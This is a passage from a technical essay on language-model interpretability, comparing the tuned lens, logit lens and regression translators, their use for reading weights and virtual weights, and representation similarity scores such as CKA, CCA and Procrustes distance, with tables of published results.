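over a set of texts. This is ordinary linear regression, with the later layer's vector as the target instead of the model's output.

| | Tuned lens | Regression |
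|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's output probabilities | The vector at a later layer |
| Mismatch to minimise | KL divergence | Squared distance |
| Possible destinations | The final layer | Any later layer |
| Offset | Yes | No |
| Training data | About 65 million tokens | 9,000 vectors |

In the 48-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues mapped each layer to the last one and checked whether the readout's top token matched the model's final top token. The two matched at 28–45% of positions in the early layers. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than without a translator. The gain was larger in BERT, where the untranslated vectors almost never gave the model's final top token in the first ten layers. In a manual check of 50 sentences in BERT, 85% of the top-five tokens from translated vectors fitted the context, compared with 53% from untranslated ones.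 Matrices fitted on Wikipedia worked nearly as well on news articles, and vice versa, so they were not specific to one kind of text.

Regression and training on KL divergence can produce different readouts when a linear map can't predict what the later layers will do. Suppose that after certain vectors the model predicts "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and a linear map can't tell which it will be. Regression returns the midpoint of the two final vectors, and the token that best matches the midpoint might be "pet", which the model never predicts. Training on KL divergence would penalise that readout. But it doesn't penalise a translator for losing information that doesn't affect the next token, such as information that a later attention head will move to another position. Regression onto an intermediate layer preserves as much of that layer's vector as it can, which is closer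 to what virtual weights between two intermediate layers would need.

Yom Din et al. and Belrose et al. each suggested comparing the two methods, but neither had done so when they published. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) later reduced the number of parameters in the regression map by passing each vector through a bottleneck with 1% of the stream's dimensions. A map this narrow may be good enough for predicting the output, but it can't convert one full basis into another because it discards 99% of the directions.

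### Testing the lens by intervening on the model

A trained readout can use patterns that the model doesn't use. To test whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues compared the directions that most affect the lens's output with those that most affect the model's.

They defined the influence of a direction v on the lens as

influence(v) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h without v))

where "h without v" is the vector h with its component along v replaced by that component's average over the dataset. (Setting the component to zero could disrupt the model for an irrelevant reason, if the component is normally large and nearly constant.) Their method, causal basis extraction, searches for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then erased each of these directions from the model's own residual stream,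 let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the final output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model, which is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on accidental patterns. The converse held less well, because erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This is partly to be expected, since Belrose and colleagues erased each direction at every token position at once. Attention can carry the effects between positions, whereas the lens works on one position at a time. Layer 18 is also a fairly easy case, because few of the model's 24 layers remain to change the prediction.

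A direction could matter equally to the lens and the model but push them towards different tokens, so Belrose and colleagues also measured stimulus-response alignment, this time in Pythia 160M. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced a vector's components along those directions with the components from another randomly chosen text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's final log probabilities. Alignment is the cosine between the two changes, weighted so that rare tokens count for little.

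Alignment was higher in later layers, where the model has less left to compute. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Each lens had its own ten directions, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the translators bring the readout closer to the way the model uses its vectors.

### Reporting the answer too early

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a translator can learn to predict what the later layers will compute, and so give the model's eventual answer instead of what the layer currently represents. Regression makes the problem easy to see. If U is the sum of all later updates, then h_L = h_l + U, and the best-fitting matrix is

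A = I + B

where B is the best linear prediction of the updates U from h_l. Some of those updates may re-encode existing information, and some may add new results. B includes whatever is linearly predictable about either. Nothing in the objective separates a change of basis from computation that the model hasn't done yet, and the same is true of training on the model's output.

For example, suppose a layer's vector records that the text is about France and that the next word should be a capital city, but the model hasn't yet computed which one. A translator trained on ordinary text could learn that the first fact adds 2 to the scores of "Paris", "French" and "wine", and that the second adds 2 to the scores of "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". "Paris" then gets 4 and every other token at most 2, so the readout's top token is "Paris" even though nothing in the vector represents Paris.

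This translator would do well on both of Belrose and colleagues' tests. Erasing the direction for France would remove "Paris" from the readout and also from the model's output, because the later layers look up the capital from the country. The direction would be influential in both, and the two changes would align. The tests can show that the lens starts from information the model uses, but not that the token it returns describes that information.

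Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They assembled six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The sets covered multi-step questions, associations, translation between languages, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and typing errors. For each lens, they recorded how highly the intermediate concept ranked among the readout's tokens at any layer, and combined the results into a score that is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

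The tuned lens scored lower than the logit lens, even though the logit lens has no translator. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts on the association and poetry prompts, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. A readout that favours the next token would show little about the concepts there.

In one of their examples, the model answers a question with "red", using "Mars" as an intermediate step. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments in the lower layers, but then showed both "Mars" and "red". With the tuned lens, "red" was already the top token at layer 38 and remained so in later layers. "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in the list, so the translators had not removed it completely, but the output's likely tokens ranked above it.

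Gurnee and colleagues' comparison may favour the Jacobian lens, which their paper introduces and which uses the model's averaged derivatives. They chose the worked examples to illustrate the weaknesses of the other two lenses, and the six larger sets test exactly what the Jacobian lens is for. These choices would not obviously favour the logit lens over the tuned lens, so the tuned lens's poor showing against the logit lens is more convincing than its poor showing against the Jacobian lens. When they removed the direction each lens assigns to the intermediate concept in multi-step questions, the effect on the output was about the same for the tuned lens as for the logit lens, so the learned translators had not found directions that affected the output more. Both effects were roughly half as large as the Jacobian lens's.

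### Early layers and uninformative positions

Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset b, which is the same for every text. The two lenses' token directions had a cosine of about 0.9, so the matrix A had changed them very little, and removing b made the two readouts almost identical. If the translator were only correcting for basis drift, A should have changed these directions most in the early layers, which are furthest from the unembedding matrix.

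This doesn't prove that the early layers share the last layer's basis. Training starts from the identity, so a matrix may stay close to it either because there was no useful rotation to find or because the optimiser failed to find one. The second explanation is realistic, since outliers prevented step-by-step training from reaching the best linear map in the GPT-2 results described earlier.

When a translator's offset dominates the readout, its effect can also be mistaken for a finding about the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens because the logit lens is unreliable, and found that frequent tokens dominate the predictions of early layers. Models may start with common words as a first guess, but the translator could also produce this pattern whatever the early layers were doing. If it can extract nothing useful from a vector, it minimises its average KL divergence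 by returning the model's average output, in which frequent tokens also dominate.

The tuned lens also does poorly where the model's output isn't a good guide to what a position represents. *LatentLens* (2026) trained translators on the positions that hold pieces of an image in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens was worse than the logit lens for three of the four and only 1.8 percentage points better for the other. This is probably because the model doesn't have to name anything at an image position, so matching its output there gives the translator little information about the image. The training set was also fairly small, at about 1.15 million image positions.

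### What a simpler translator can and can't test

Nadaf also found that translation can make answers slightly harder to read. The experiments used 12 short tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf extracted a function vector, a direction that makes the model perform the task when added to the residual stream. In a separate test without function vectors, Nadaf compared how often the correct answer was among the top ten tokens with and without translators.

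| Model | Without translator | With translator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1 instruct | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Mistral base | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral instruct | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-2 base | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2 instruct | 3.9% | 3.8% |

There was a small drop in both Llama and both Mistral models, a tiny one in the Gemma instruct model, and no significant change in the Gemma base model. Nadaf calls this method a tuned lens, but its translators are the restricted ones described earlier, which can't rotate anything and are trained to minimise squared distance instead of KL divergence. The table is therefore weak evidence against Belrose and colleagues' version.

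It is better evidence that bringing vectors closer to the final ones needn't make them easier to read. Layers with larger corrections tended to lose more readability (correlation −0.48). Nadaf suggests that squared distance mostly reflects high-variance directions, which carry grammar and position rather than answers. Scaling each coordinate separately can also distort a direction that is spread over several of them. If the factors for two coordinates are 2 and 0.5, the direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), a rotation of about 31 degrees.

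Some answers may be impossible to decode with any affine map. In the Gemma instruct model, the logit lens and Nadaf's translators found a word's first letter in the top ten at most 8% of the time, at their best layer. A small nonlinear network trained on the correct answers scored 91% on words it had not seen, compared with 35% for an identical network trained on shuffled answers. But a more powerful decoder can compute more of the answer itself, and this one may have learned to spell from a vector that only identified the word. Affine translators limit this problem, but they miss anything a later layer has to process nonlinearly. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of an attention head whose output points to the answer only after a later MLP has processed it. The head gets a low score with or without the tuned lens.

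### Predictions as the intended use

The obvious reply to the main objection is that the tuned lens was meant to predict the output. Belrose and colleagues describe its readouts as "latent predictions", and a good early prediction isn't an error by that standard. Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish what a model is likely to predict from what it is computing. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses and found that the tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was the worst.

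Predictions can be useful even if they reveal little about intermediate steps. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of readouts across layers to detect prompt injections, which are inserted instructions meant to hijack a model. In Pythia 12B, their detector separated normal prompts from hijacked ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most tasks. However, a standard detector that used a middle layer's vectors without any lens performed about as well, so the translators weren't essential for detection.

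Readouts from intermediate layers can also be more accurate than the model's final output. When Belrose and colleagues gave three models examples with wrong labels, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer, then fell to chance by the last. Earlier researchers had found a similar pattern in other models using the plain logit lens, so the learned translators probably don't fully explain it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested sequences from an artificial random process with known next-symbol probabilities. At intermediate layers, the tuned lens came closer to those probabilities than the model's final output did, even though the translators were trained only on that output. The paper suggests that later layers may pull the prediction back towards what is typical of ordinary text.

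Some evidence suggests that translators can reveal intermediate steps. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), translators raised decoding accuracy in a model's middle layers from 5–8% to 30–36%. The paper then decoded individual components while the model completed a phrase about "the best of times" with "worst". One component in layer 5 decoded to "opposite", a plausible step towards "worst". The relevant components also became readable about six layers earlier than with the logit lens. But a component in layer 3 already decoded to "worst", which the full readout ranked first only in layers 9 to 11. That component could be an early contribution to the answer, or its translator could have predicted the answer from the context.

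Researchers who still use the tuned lens to look for intermediate content need a way to allow for this. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) counts an intermediate answer as present if it is among the top 100 tokens at any layer, at either of two positions. A list that long should include many concepts that rank below the likely output tokens. But a concept can also qualify more easily just because it is associated with the topic, as "London" did in the example about France, so the criterion needs a comparison with related concepts that the model had no reason to compute.

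## Do translators improve the reading of weights?

Belrose and colleagues also tried their translators on weights, in a short appendix to the tuned lens paper. This appears to be the only published direct test of whether translators improve embedding-space readings. The gains were small and mostly did not carry over to other models.

### Scoring the word lists

The translated version of an embedding-space reading first applies the translator of the layer that the weight vector v comes from:

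plain reading: top tokens of W_U v

translated reading: top tokens of W_U (A_l v + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues compared the two in Pythia 125M on the neurons' read rows and write columns, and on the singular vectors of the MLP and attention matrices.

To avoid judging all the lists by hand, they scored each list by how similar its tokens are to one another. They looked up every token in BPEmb, a ready-made set of vectors in which related words lie close together, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs, so "red, green, blue" scores higher than "red, Tuesday, of". The scores mostly agreed with human judgement, but were sometimes too low for lists whose tokens share a grammatical role rather than a meaning.

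As a control, they shuffled the entries of each matrix at random, which keeps the individual numbers but destroys any structure. The control turned out to be essential. Shuffled weights scored about 0.07 with the logit lens but 0.12 to 0.15 with the tuned lens, so the translators made even meaningless vectors look more coherent. Only the gap between real and shuffled weights is informative:

| Weights | Gap with logit lens | Gap with tuned lens |
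|---|---|---|
| OV, right singular vectors | 0.0469 | 0.0510 |
| OV, left singular vectors | 0.0047 | 0.0076 |
| QK, right singular vectors | 0.0476 | 0.0502 |
| QK, left singular vectors | 0.0048 | 0.0063 |
| W_in, singular vectors | 0.0056 | 0.0030 |
| W_in, neurons' read rows | 0.0175 | 0.0302 |
| W_out, singular vectors | 0.0037 | 0.0033 |
| W_out, neurons' write columns | 0.0108 | 0.0098 |

(The paper stores its matrices the other way round, so it lists the neurons' vectors as W_in columns and W_out rows.)

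With the tuned lens, the gap shrank in three of the eight rows, although Belrose and colleagues describe it as consistently larger. The QK rows probably shouldn't count, because their scores for real weights match the OV scores to four decimal places, on both sides and with both lenses, even though the shuffled scores differ. Most likely the OV results went into the table twice. Without the QK rows, the gap grew in three rows and shrank in three, and only the read rows show a large gain.

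The result also depends on how one measures the gap. For OV right singular vectors, real weights scored 67% higher than shuffled ones with the logit lens, but only 44% higher with the tuned lens. By this relative measure, the tuned lens did worse in all eight rows. It would be better to compare the gap with the spread of the shuffled scores, but the averages don't include that spread.

Averages also hide how much the lists vary in coherence. Most OV singular vectors were no more coherent than shuffled ones, and a minority with very high scores produced the gap. The table has only one average for each kind of weight, so it can't show whether translation helped most in the early layers, as one would expect if it were correcting for drift.

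In preliminary experiments on larger models, the improvement was much smaller and both lenses did poorly. This is a bad sign for the method, because translators clearly improved predictions from the activations of larger models. Evidently, a translator can work well on activations without helping much with weights.

### Switching off toxic neurons

A coherent word list can still misdescribe a neuron, so editing the model is a better test. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues had made GPT-2 medium less toxic by strengthening neurons whose word lists looked harmless. Belrose and colleagues found that most such neurons were merely neutral, with lists of words like "the" and "and", so they instead set the activations of the neurons with the most toxic lists to zero. To find these neurons, they had Google's Perspective API rate the top 30 tokens of each write column for toxicity.

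The table shows the share of OPT-125M's generated texts that were toxic after each edit.

| Neurons switched off | Chosen with logit lens | Chosen with tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Editing neurons chosen with the tuned lens reduced toxicity more at every step, and editing ten of them reduced it slightly more than editing twenty chosen with the logit lens. Perplexity rose only from 27.66 to 27.73 with either lens, so the edits didn't reduce toxicity simply by making the model worse at predicting text.

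The same edit produced no significant reduction with either lens on GPT-2 medium, GPT-Neo-125M or two Pythia models. The paper describes the two lenses as equivalent on these models, which is true only in the sense that both failed. OPT-125M may be a favourable case for translators, because the logit lens does especially badly on it.

Even the success on OPT-125M may have little to do with basis drift. As explained earlier, a plain reading of a write column gives the neuron's direct effect on the logits even when the basis drifts. But the toxicity of the generated text depends on the neuron's total effect, including what later layers do with its output. A translator learns some of the average effect of those layers, which could make it more useful for choosing which neurons to switch off. This helps with editing a model, but the resulting word list describes the neuron together with the layers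 after it.

### Why the offset doesn't apply to weights

As written, Belrose and colleagues' formula adds the offset b to every weight vector they read. This is hard to justify, because b is a correction to a whole stream vector, whereas a write column is only a change to one. If a neuron adds v to the stream vector h, the translated vector changes by

(A(h + v) + b) − (Ah + b) = Av

The offset cancels, so a translated write column should be Av alone.

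Including b mixes the neuron's own tokens with tokens whose scores the lens raises for every text. Suppose b adds 3 to the score of "the", and Av adds 1 to the score of "Paris". The translated reading then ranks "the" first, but it would rank "Paris" first if v were four times as long in the same direction. This is a particular problem for singular vectors, which have length 1 by convention and an arbitrary sign. Without b, reversing the sign would simply reverse the order of the token list, but with b it can give an unrelated list.

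The offset may also explain why shuffled weights scored higher with the tuned lens. Adding the same b to every vector pushes all the lists towards the same tokens, and if those tokens resemble one another, every score rises. The effect would be strongest for short vectors, which might be why shuffled write columns scored 0.153 and shuffled singular vectors only about 0.116. Repeating the comparison with A alone would test this explanation.

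Without the offset, though, the translator could change weight readings very little in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the first third of a Claude model, A was close to the identity and b accounted for nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage. The two lenses' token directions had a cosine of about 0.9, so their scores for a randomly chosen weight vector would have a correlation of about 0.9. Some tokens would change rank, but an unreadable list would probably stay unreadable. This is an inference from measurements on activations, since nobody seems to have tested it on weights.

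Weight decay is another reason not to take a near-identity matrix as proof that the early layers share the final layer's basis. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, point out that each translator matrix A has the form I + W, so weight decay pulls A towards the identity by shrinking W. A therefore differs from the identity only where the difference improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

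Another kind of linear map does find readable content in early layers. The post *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* derives its maps from modified derivatives of the model instead of training them to match the output. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the readout at "sushi" included "Japan" as early as layer 2. When the directions for intermediate concepts like "Japan" were deleted in only the first half of the layers, accuracy usually fell more with these maps' directions than with the logit lens's. This suggests that early layers hold useful information in directions that don't match the unembedding matrix, even if the tuned lens's matrices barely change there.

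### Read rows need the inverse

Leaving out the offset is enough to translate a write column, but a read row needs a different matrix. A neuron's response to the stream is the inner product kᵀh, and translating the stream vector shouldn't change it. Since

kᵀh = (A⁻ᵀk)ᵀ(Ah)

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, the translated read row must be A⁻ᵀk. For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the distinction disappears. But a translator can also stretch and shrink directions.

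For example, suppose A doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one. A neuron with read row (1, 1) has a response of 2 to the stream vector (1, 1), which A translates to (2, 0.5). Multiplying the read row by A gives (2, 0.5) and a response of 4.25 to the translated vector. Multiplying it by A⁻ᵀ instead gives (0.5, 2) and the correct response of 2.

Belrose and colleagues multiplied read rows by A, which gives a meaningful comparison but not a translation. The tuned lens detects each token by taking the inner product of the stream vector with a particular direction, and W_U A k measures how closely the neuron's read row k matches each of those directions. The comparison may be useful, since read rows showed the largest gain in the table. But it does not show which of the final layer's directions would activate the neuron.

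### A translated virtual weight

William_S's suggestion was to translate between layers before multiplying their weights. For an earlier layer l and a later layer m, this gives

W_in A_m⁻¹ A_l W_out

A_l converts what the earlier component writes into the final layer's form, and A_m⁻¹ converts the result into the form that layer m reads. The offsets drop out because the earlier component's output is again only a change to the stream. If the two layers have the same translator, the matrices cancel and leave the ordinary virtual weight, W_in W_out.

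In the earlier two-dimensional example, a middle layer moved an early neuron's output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which made the ordinary virtual weights wrong for both later neurons. If the translators capture this move, A_m⁻¹ A_l maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both virtual weights are correct.

But the correction also changes what a virtual weight measures. Let P be the average linear effect of the layers between l and m, including the skip connections, and let R be the same for the layers after m. If the translators captured these effects perfectly, A_l would be RP and A_m would be R, so

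A_m⁻¹ A_l = R⁻¹RP = P

The computation after layer m cancels, as it should, but P still includes everything the intermediate layers do with the earlier component's output at the same token position, whether they re-encode it, erase it or compute something new from it. The translated virtual weight therefore estimates the earlier component's total effect rather than its direct connection to the later one.

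Suppose an early neuron writes "France", a middle layer responds by adding "Paris", and a late neuron reads only "Paris". The translated virtual weight between the two neurons is large, although the late neuron doesn't read anything the early neuron wrote. This is useful for finding out whether the early neuron influences the late one, but someone using it to trace the circuit would miss the essential step in the middle layer. The ordinary virtual weight correctly shows no direct connection, with or without drift.

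### When the correction would fail

The cancellation requires A_m to have an inverse, ideally one that doesn't magnify small errors. Lawson and colleagues showed that inverting the translators is at least feasible. They trained a single sparse autoencoder on the stream vectors of all layers. In one version, they translated each layer's vectors before passing them to the autoencoder, then used the inverse to convert its reconstructions back. The table compares the results with and without translation. The loss increase is how much worse the model predicts text when a reconstruction replaces the original stream vector.

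| Model | Reconstruction error, plain | Reconstruction error, translated | Loss increase, plain | Loss increase, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

In Pythia-410m, translation slightly reduced the reconstruction error but doubled the harm to the model's predictions. Lawson and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on the translated vectors, but putting a reconstruction back into the model requires inverting the translation. If the inverse magnifies errors in some directions, that would explain the discrepancy, though the remaining errors might also lie in directions that matter more to the model. The negative value for Pythia-160m is also strange, since it means the model predicted better with the reconstructions than with its own vectors.

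Inverses are likely to cause trouble because they amplify the directions that translators shrink. Many layers still hold information about the input token, which the unembedding matrix would decode as a prediction of the same token. The next token is usually different, so a good translator has to suppress that information. Suppose that, for a direction carrying this information, A_m shrinks it to 1% of its length and A_l shrinks it to 2%. Both translators work well as lenses, and the difference between them hardly affects any prediction. But A_m⁻¹ multiplies the direction by 100, so the translated virtual weight doubles every connection that uses it, even if the direction did not change between the two layers.

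If a direction has no effect on the next token, the training objective doesn't constrain the translators in that direction. Weight decay then tends to leave both matrices close to the identity there, so the translated virtual weight is about the same as the ordinary one. Translators therefore wouldn't correct virtual weights for information that matters only at other token positions, such as what an attention head will later copy elsewhere. Many of the connections that researchers study with virtual weights carry this kind of information.

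Features that occur together in text cause another problem. Suppose two features always have the same strength, so that every stream vector has the form (x, x), and the later layers double the first feature and delete the second. The correct map takes (x, y) to (2x, 0), but a map that takes (x, y) to (x + y, 0) fits the training data equally well. If a neuron writes only the first feature, (1, 0), the correct result is (2, 0) and the fitted map gives (1, 0). Tests on ordinary activations can't detect this error, because it appears only when the two features differ in strength. The error is more likely to affect weights than activations, since a write column is a single component that may never occur alone in a real stream vector.

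A researcher could avoid the inverse by fitting a map A_(l→m) directly from layer l to layer m, as Yom Din and colleagues did by regression. The researcher would then compute W_in A_(l→m) W_out. The direct map would also preserve more of the information that doesn't affect the next token. But it would still include the computation between the two layers, and features that occur together would still distort it.

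### Recovering the input token

The second map proposed in William_S's note would be trained to recover the input token from each layer. It would address part of the difficulty, because later components often depend on the input token. An induction head, for example, relies on a record of which token came before each position, and training a translator only to predict the next token does little to make it preserve that record.

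The note doesn't explain how to combine the two maps. One could translate the earlier layer's vector with both of its maps, then find the vector at layer m whose translations under that layer's two maps best match the results. Keeping the input information would make the inverse more stable in the directions that the output translator suppresses. The combination would still miss anything that doesn't help recover either token, such as an intermediate concept that the model will use at a later position.

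A neuron's input side is easier to read as words because doing so doesn't require an inverse. Let D_l be a matrix fitted to predict layer l's stream vector from the input token's embedding. If e_t is the embedding of token t, then kᵀD_l e_t estimates how strongly that token activates a neuron with read row k. The context also affects the stream vector, so the estimate works best for neurons that respond to particular tokens.

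Elhelo and Geva mention a simpler version of this idea that needs no training. Gould and colleagues passed the embeddings through the model's own first MLP before multiplying them by an attention head's weights. This accounts for some of what the first layer does, and the first layer is where the stream changes most sharply. With a fitted map on each side, the full table for a head in layer l would be

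W_U A_l W_OV D_l E

where D_l converts the input embeddings into the form the head reads, and A_l converts what the head writes into the form the unembedding matrix reads. As before, including A_l would make the table describe the head together with the average effect of the later layers.

### An untested proposal

No published work appears to have computed translated virtual weights, and most researchers who read weights as words still use the model's own matrices. Elhelo and Geva suggested that linear mappings might improve their results in early layers, but left this to future work. *Backward Lens* (2024), which extends embedding-space reading to the gradients that update a model's weights, leaves out learned translators because they mainly shortcut the model's computation and need separate training.

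Others have looked for the best matrix already in the model, or for the layers where the unembedding matrix works well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read sparse autoencoder features through the embedding and unembedding matrices, using both the vectors that detect a feature and those that write it. Reading the write vectors through the unembedding matrix generally worked best. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* reports that its method beat chance in early, middle and late layers, with the strongest gains in the middle and late ones. Translators would be most valuable in the early layers, where these methods tend to be weaker.

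The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, in which mover heads copy names into the prediction, would be a good test of the proposal. In the experiments described earlier, Merullo and colleagues deleted and replaced individual components of that circuit's heads and measured the effects. The test could compare how well ordinary and translated virtual weights predict those effects, with translators taken from the wrong layers as a control. If the wrong translators did as well as the right ones, any improvement over ordinary weights would have to come from something other than correcting the change of basis.

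## What can similarity scores and stitching layers establish?

Before the tuned lens, researchers compared layers using methods mostly developed on image classifiers. A similarity score is a number computed from the vectors at two layers. A stitching layer is a trained map that joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and the combined network's performance measures how compatible the two halves are. The halves can also come from the same model, cut at different depths, so both methods look like ways to check whether a model's layers share a basis.

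### What the scores measure

To compare two layers, researchers run the same n texts through the model and record one vector per text at each layer. The vectors form the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and for most scores each column first has its average subtracted. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its usual linear form, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars again stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that this formula compares pairs of texts rather than coordinates. XXᵀ is a table of inner products between every pair of texts at one layer, YYᵀ is the same table for the other layer, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables. It is high if texts that resemble one another at one layer also do so at the other.

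Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers by finding a direction in each such that the texts' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and averages the correlations to get a score. A variant, PWCCA, gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of the representation.

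The orthogonal Procrustes distance is whatever difference remains after the best rotation of one set of vectors onto the other:

min over R of ‖Y − XR‖², where RᵀR = I

(The condition on R also allows reflections.) The fourth score, mutual nearest neighbours, uses only distances. A text's neighbours at a given layer are the k texts with the closest vectors, and the score is the average share of neighbours that the two layers have in common.

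The table shows whether each score changes when one of the two layers changes in a given way. In the last row, the closest vectors are those with the highest cosine similarity.

| Score | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Shift of the average | Stretching some directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | No | No | No | Yes |
| CCA | No | No | No | No |
| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | No | No | Yes | Yes |

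### A rotation that no score detects

Suppose four texts have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) at one layer, and a later layer rotates them all 90 degrees anticlockwise, to (0, 1), (0, −1), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Each vector is perpendicular to its original, so the cosine between the two is 0. But if the rows of X are the original vectors and the rows of Y are the rotated ones, the squared entries of YᵀX add up to 68, and XᵀX and YᵀY each have a Frobenius norm of √68, so CKA is 68/68 = 1. The canonical correlations are also 1, the Procrustes distance is 0, and every text has the same neighbours as before.

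A neuron with read row (1, 0) would respond to the first two texts at the earlier layer but only to the last two at the later layer. A perfect score can therefore occur even with complete basis drift, so it doesn't justify multiplying one layer's weights by the other's.

The scores ignore rotation by design. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to compare separately trained networks, whose bases differ arbitrarily, so they argued that a good score should be unaffected by rotation. Weight-based interpretability needs a score that detects rotation, because a rotation between layers would invalidate its methods.

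A high score can still suggest that a simple map between two layers exists, but it doesn't provide the map. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the kind of quantity that CKA measures, to bound the error of a stitched network.

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map, while CKA is not. Stretching the horizontal coordinate in the example by a factor of 4 lowers CKA to 0.47 but leaves both canonical correlations at 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with CCA's invariance can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are texts. With 500 texts and a 768-dimensional stream, CCA would typically give perfect correlations even between unrelated layers.

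Small samples also inflate CKA, though less drastically. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors in d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d). In the smallest GPT-2, where d = 768, this gives 0.5 for 768 texts and 0.07 for 10,000.

Low scores can be more informative about drift than high ones, because no rotation can lower them. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares the ten nearest neighbours of each of 2,048 web texts across the layers of 24 language models. Layers at different depths of one model tended to give different neighbours, while layers at corresponding depths of different models tended to give similar ones. For one text, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common, but layer 10 shared seven of its ten with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

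A pure rotation between layers 10 and 30 would have kept all ten neighbours, so the difference between these layers must involve more than basis drift. But a few strong features may account for much of that difference. Many of the neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter, and a later layer might give that feature less weight.

### Outliers and neglected directions

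A single large coordinate can dominate CKA, as it can dominate covariance similarity. CKA can be close to 1 when two layers share such a coordinate but their other coordinates are unrelated, and close to 0 when only one layer has it but the layers are otherwise identical.

Individual texts can have a similar effect. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that if two large sets of vectors differ only in the vector for one text, moving that vector far enough away brings CKA close to zero. The move may have no effect on the next layer, if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it. The paper also shows that one can raise or lower CKA with little effect on what a network does.

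Scores based on shared neighbours can also be sensitive to a few outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) perturbed 2% of the points in a representation and left the rest identical. As the perturbation grew, both CKA and a mutual-nearest-neighbour score eventually fell to near zero. The paper recommends ordinal scores, for which the effect of outliers depends only on their number.

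These weaknesses affect how to interpret the blocks of similar layers that CKA finds in language models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) reports three blocks in Pythia 6.9B: the first three layers, the last layer, and everything in between. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced similar blocks in image classifiers to a few dominant data points. In Pythia 12B, a larger model of the same family, the two outlier coordinates described earlier appear at layer 4. The first block in Pythia 6.9B ends at about the same layer, so outliers may explain part of that boundary.

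CKA can also miss changes that lower a classifier's accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, removed more and more of the low-variance directions from a layer's vectors and measured how closely each score tracked the resulting loss of accuracy in a simple classifier. For vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the rank correlation with that loss was 0.63 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.95 for PWCCA. CKA did best in a second test, which favored scores that were insensitive to differences between training runs, with 0.87 compared with 0.78 for PWCCA and 0.68 for Procrustes distance.

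### The rotation that Procrustes supplies

Similarity scores do not supply a map, but calculating Procrustes distance can also produce one, the rotation R. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. For the four texts in the example, this gives exactly the 90-degree turn.

A researcher could then correct a virtual weight by computing W_in Rᵀ W_out, with the transpose because X and Y store vectors as rows. A rotation has practical advantages over the tuned lens's matrices because its inverse is its transpose. Read rows and write columns therefore need the same matrix, and undoing the rotation can't magnify errors. The distance that remains after rotating also measures how much of the change between the layers a rotation fails to explain. In Oskin's small models, that was about two thirds for the stream as a whole between layers 1 and 6.

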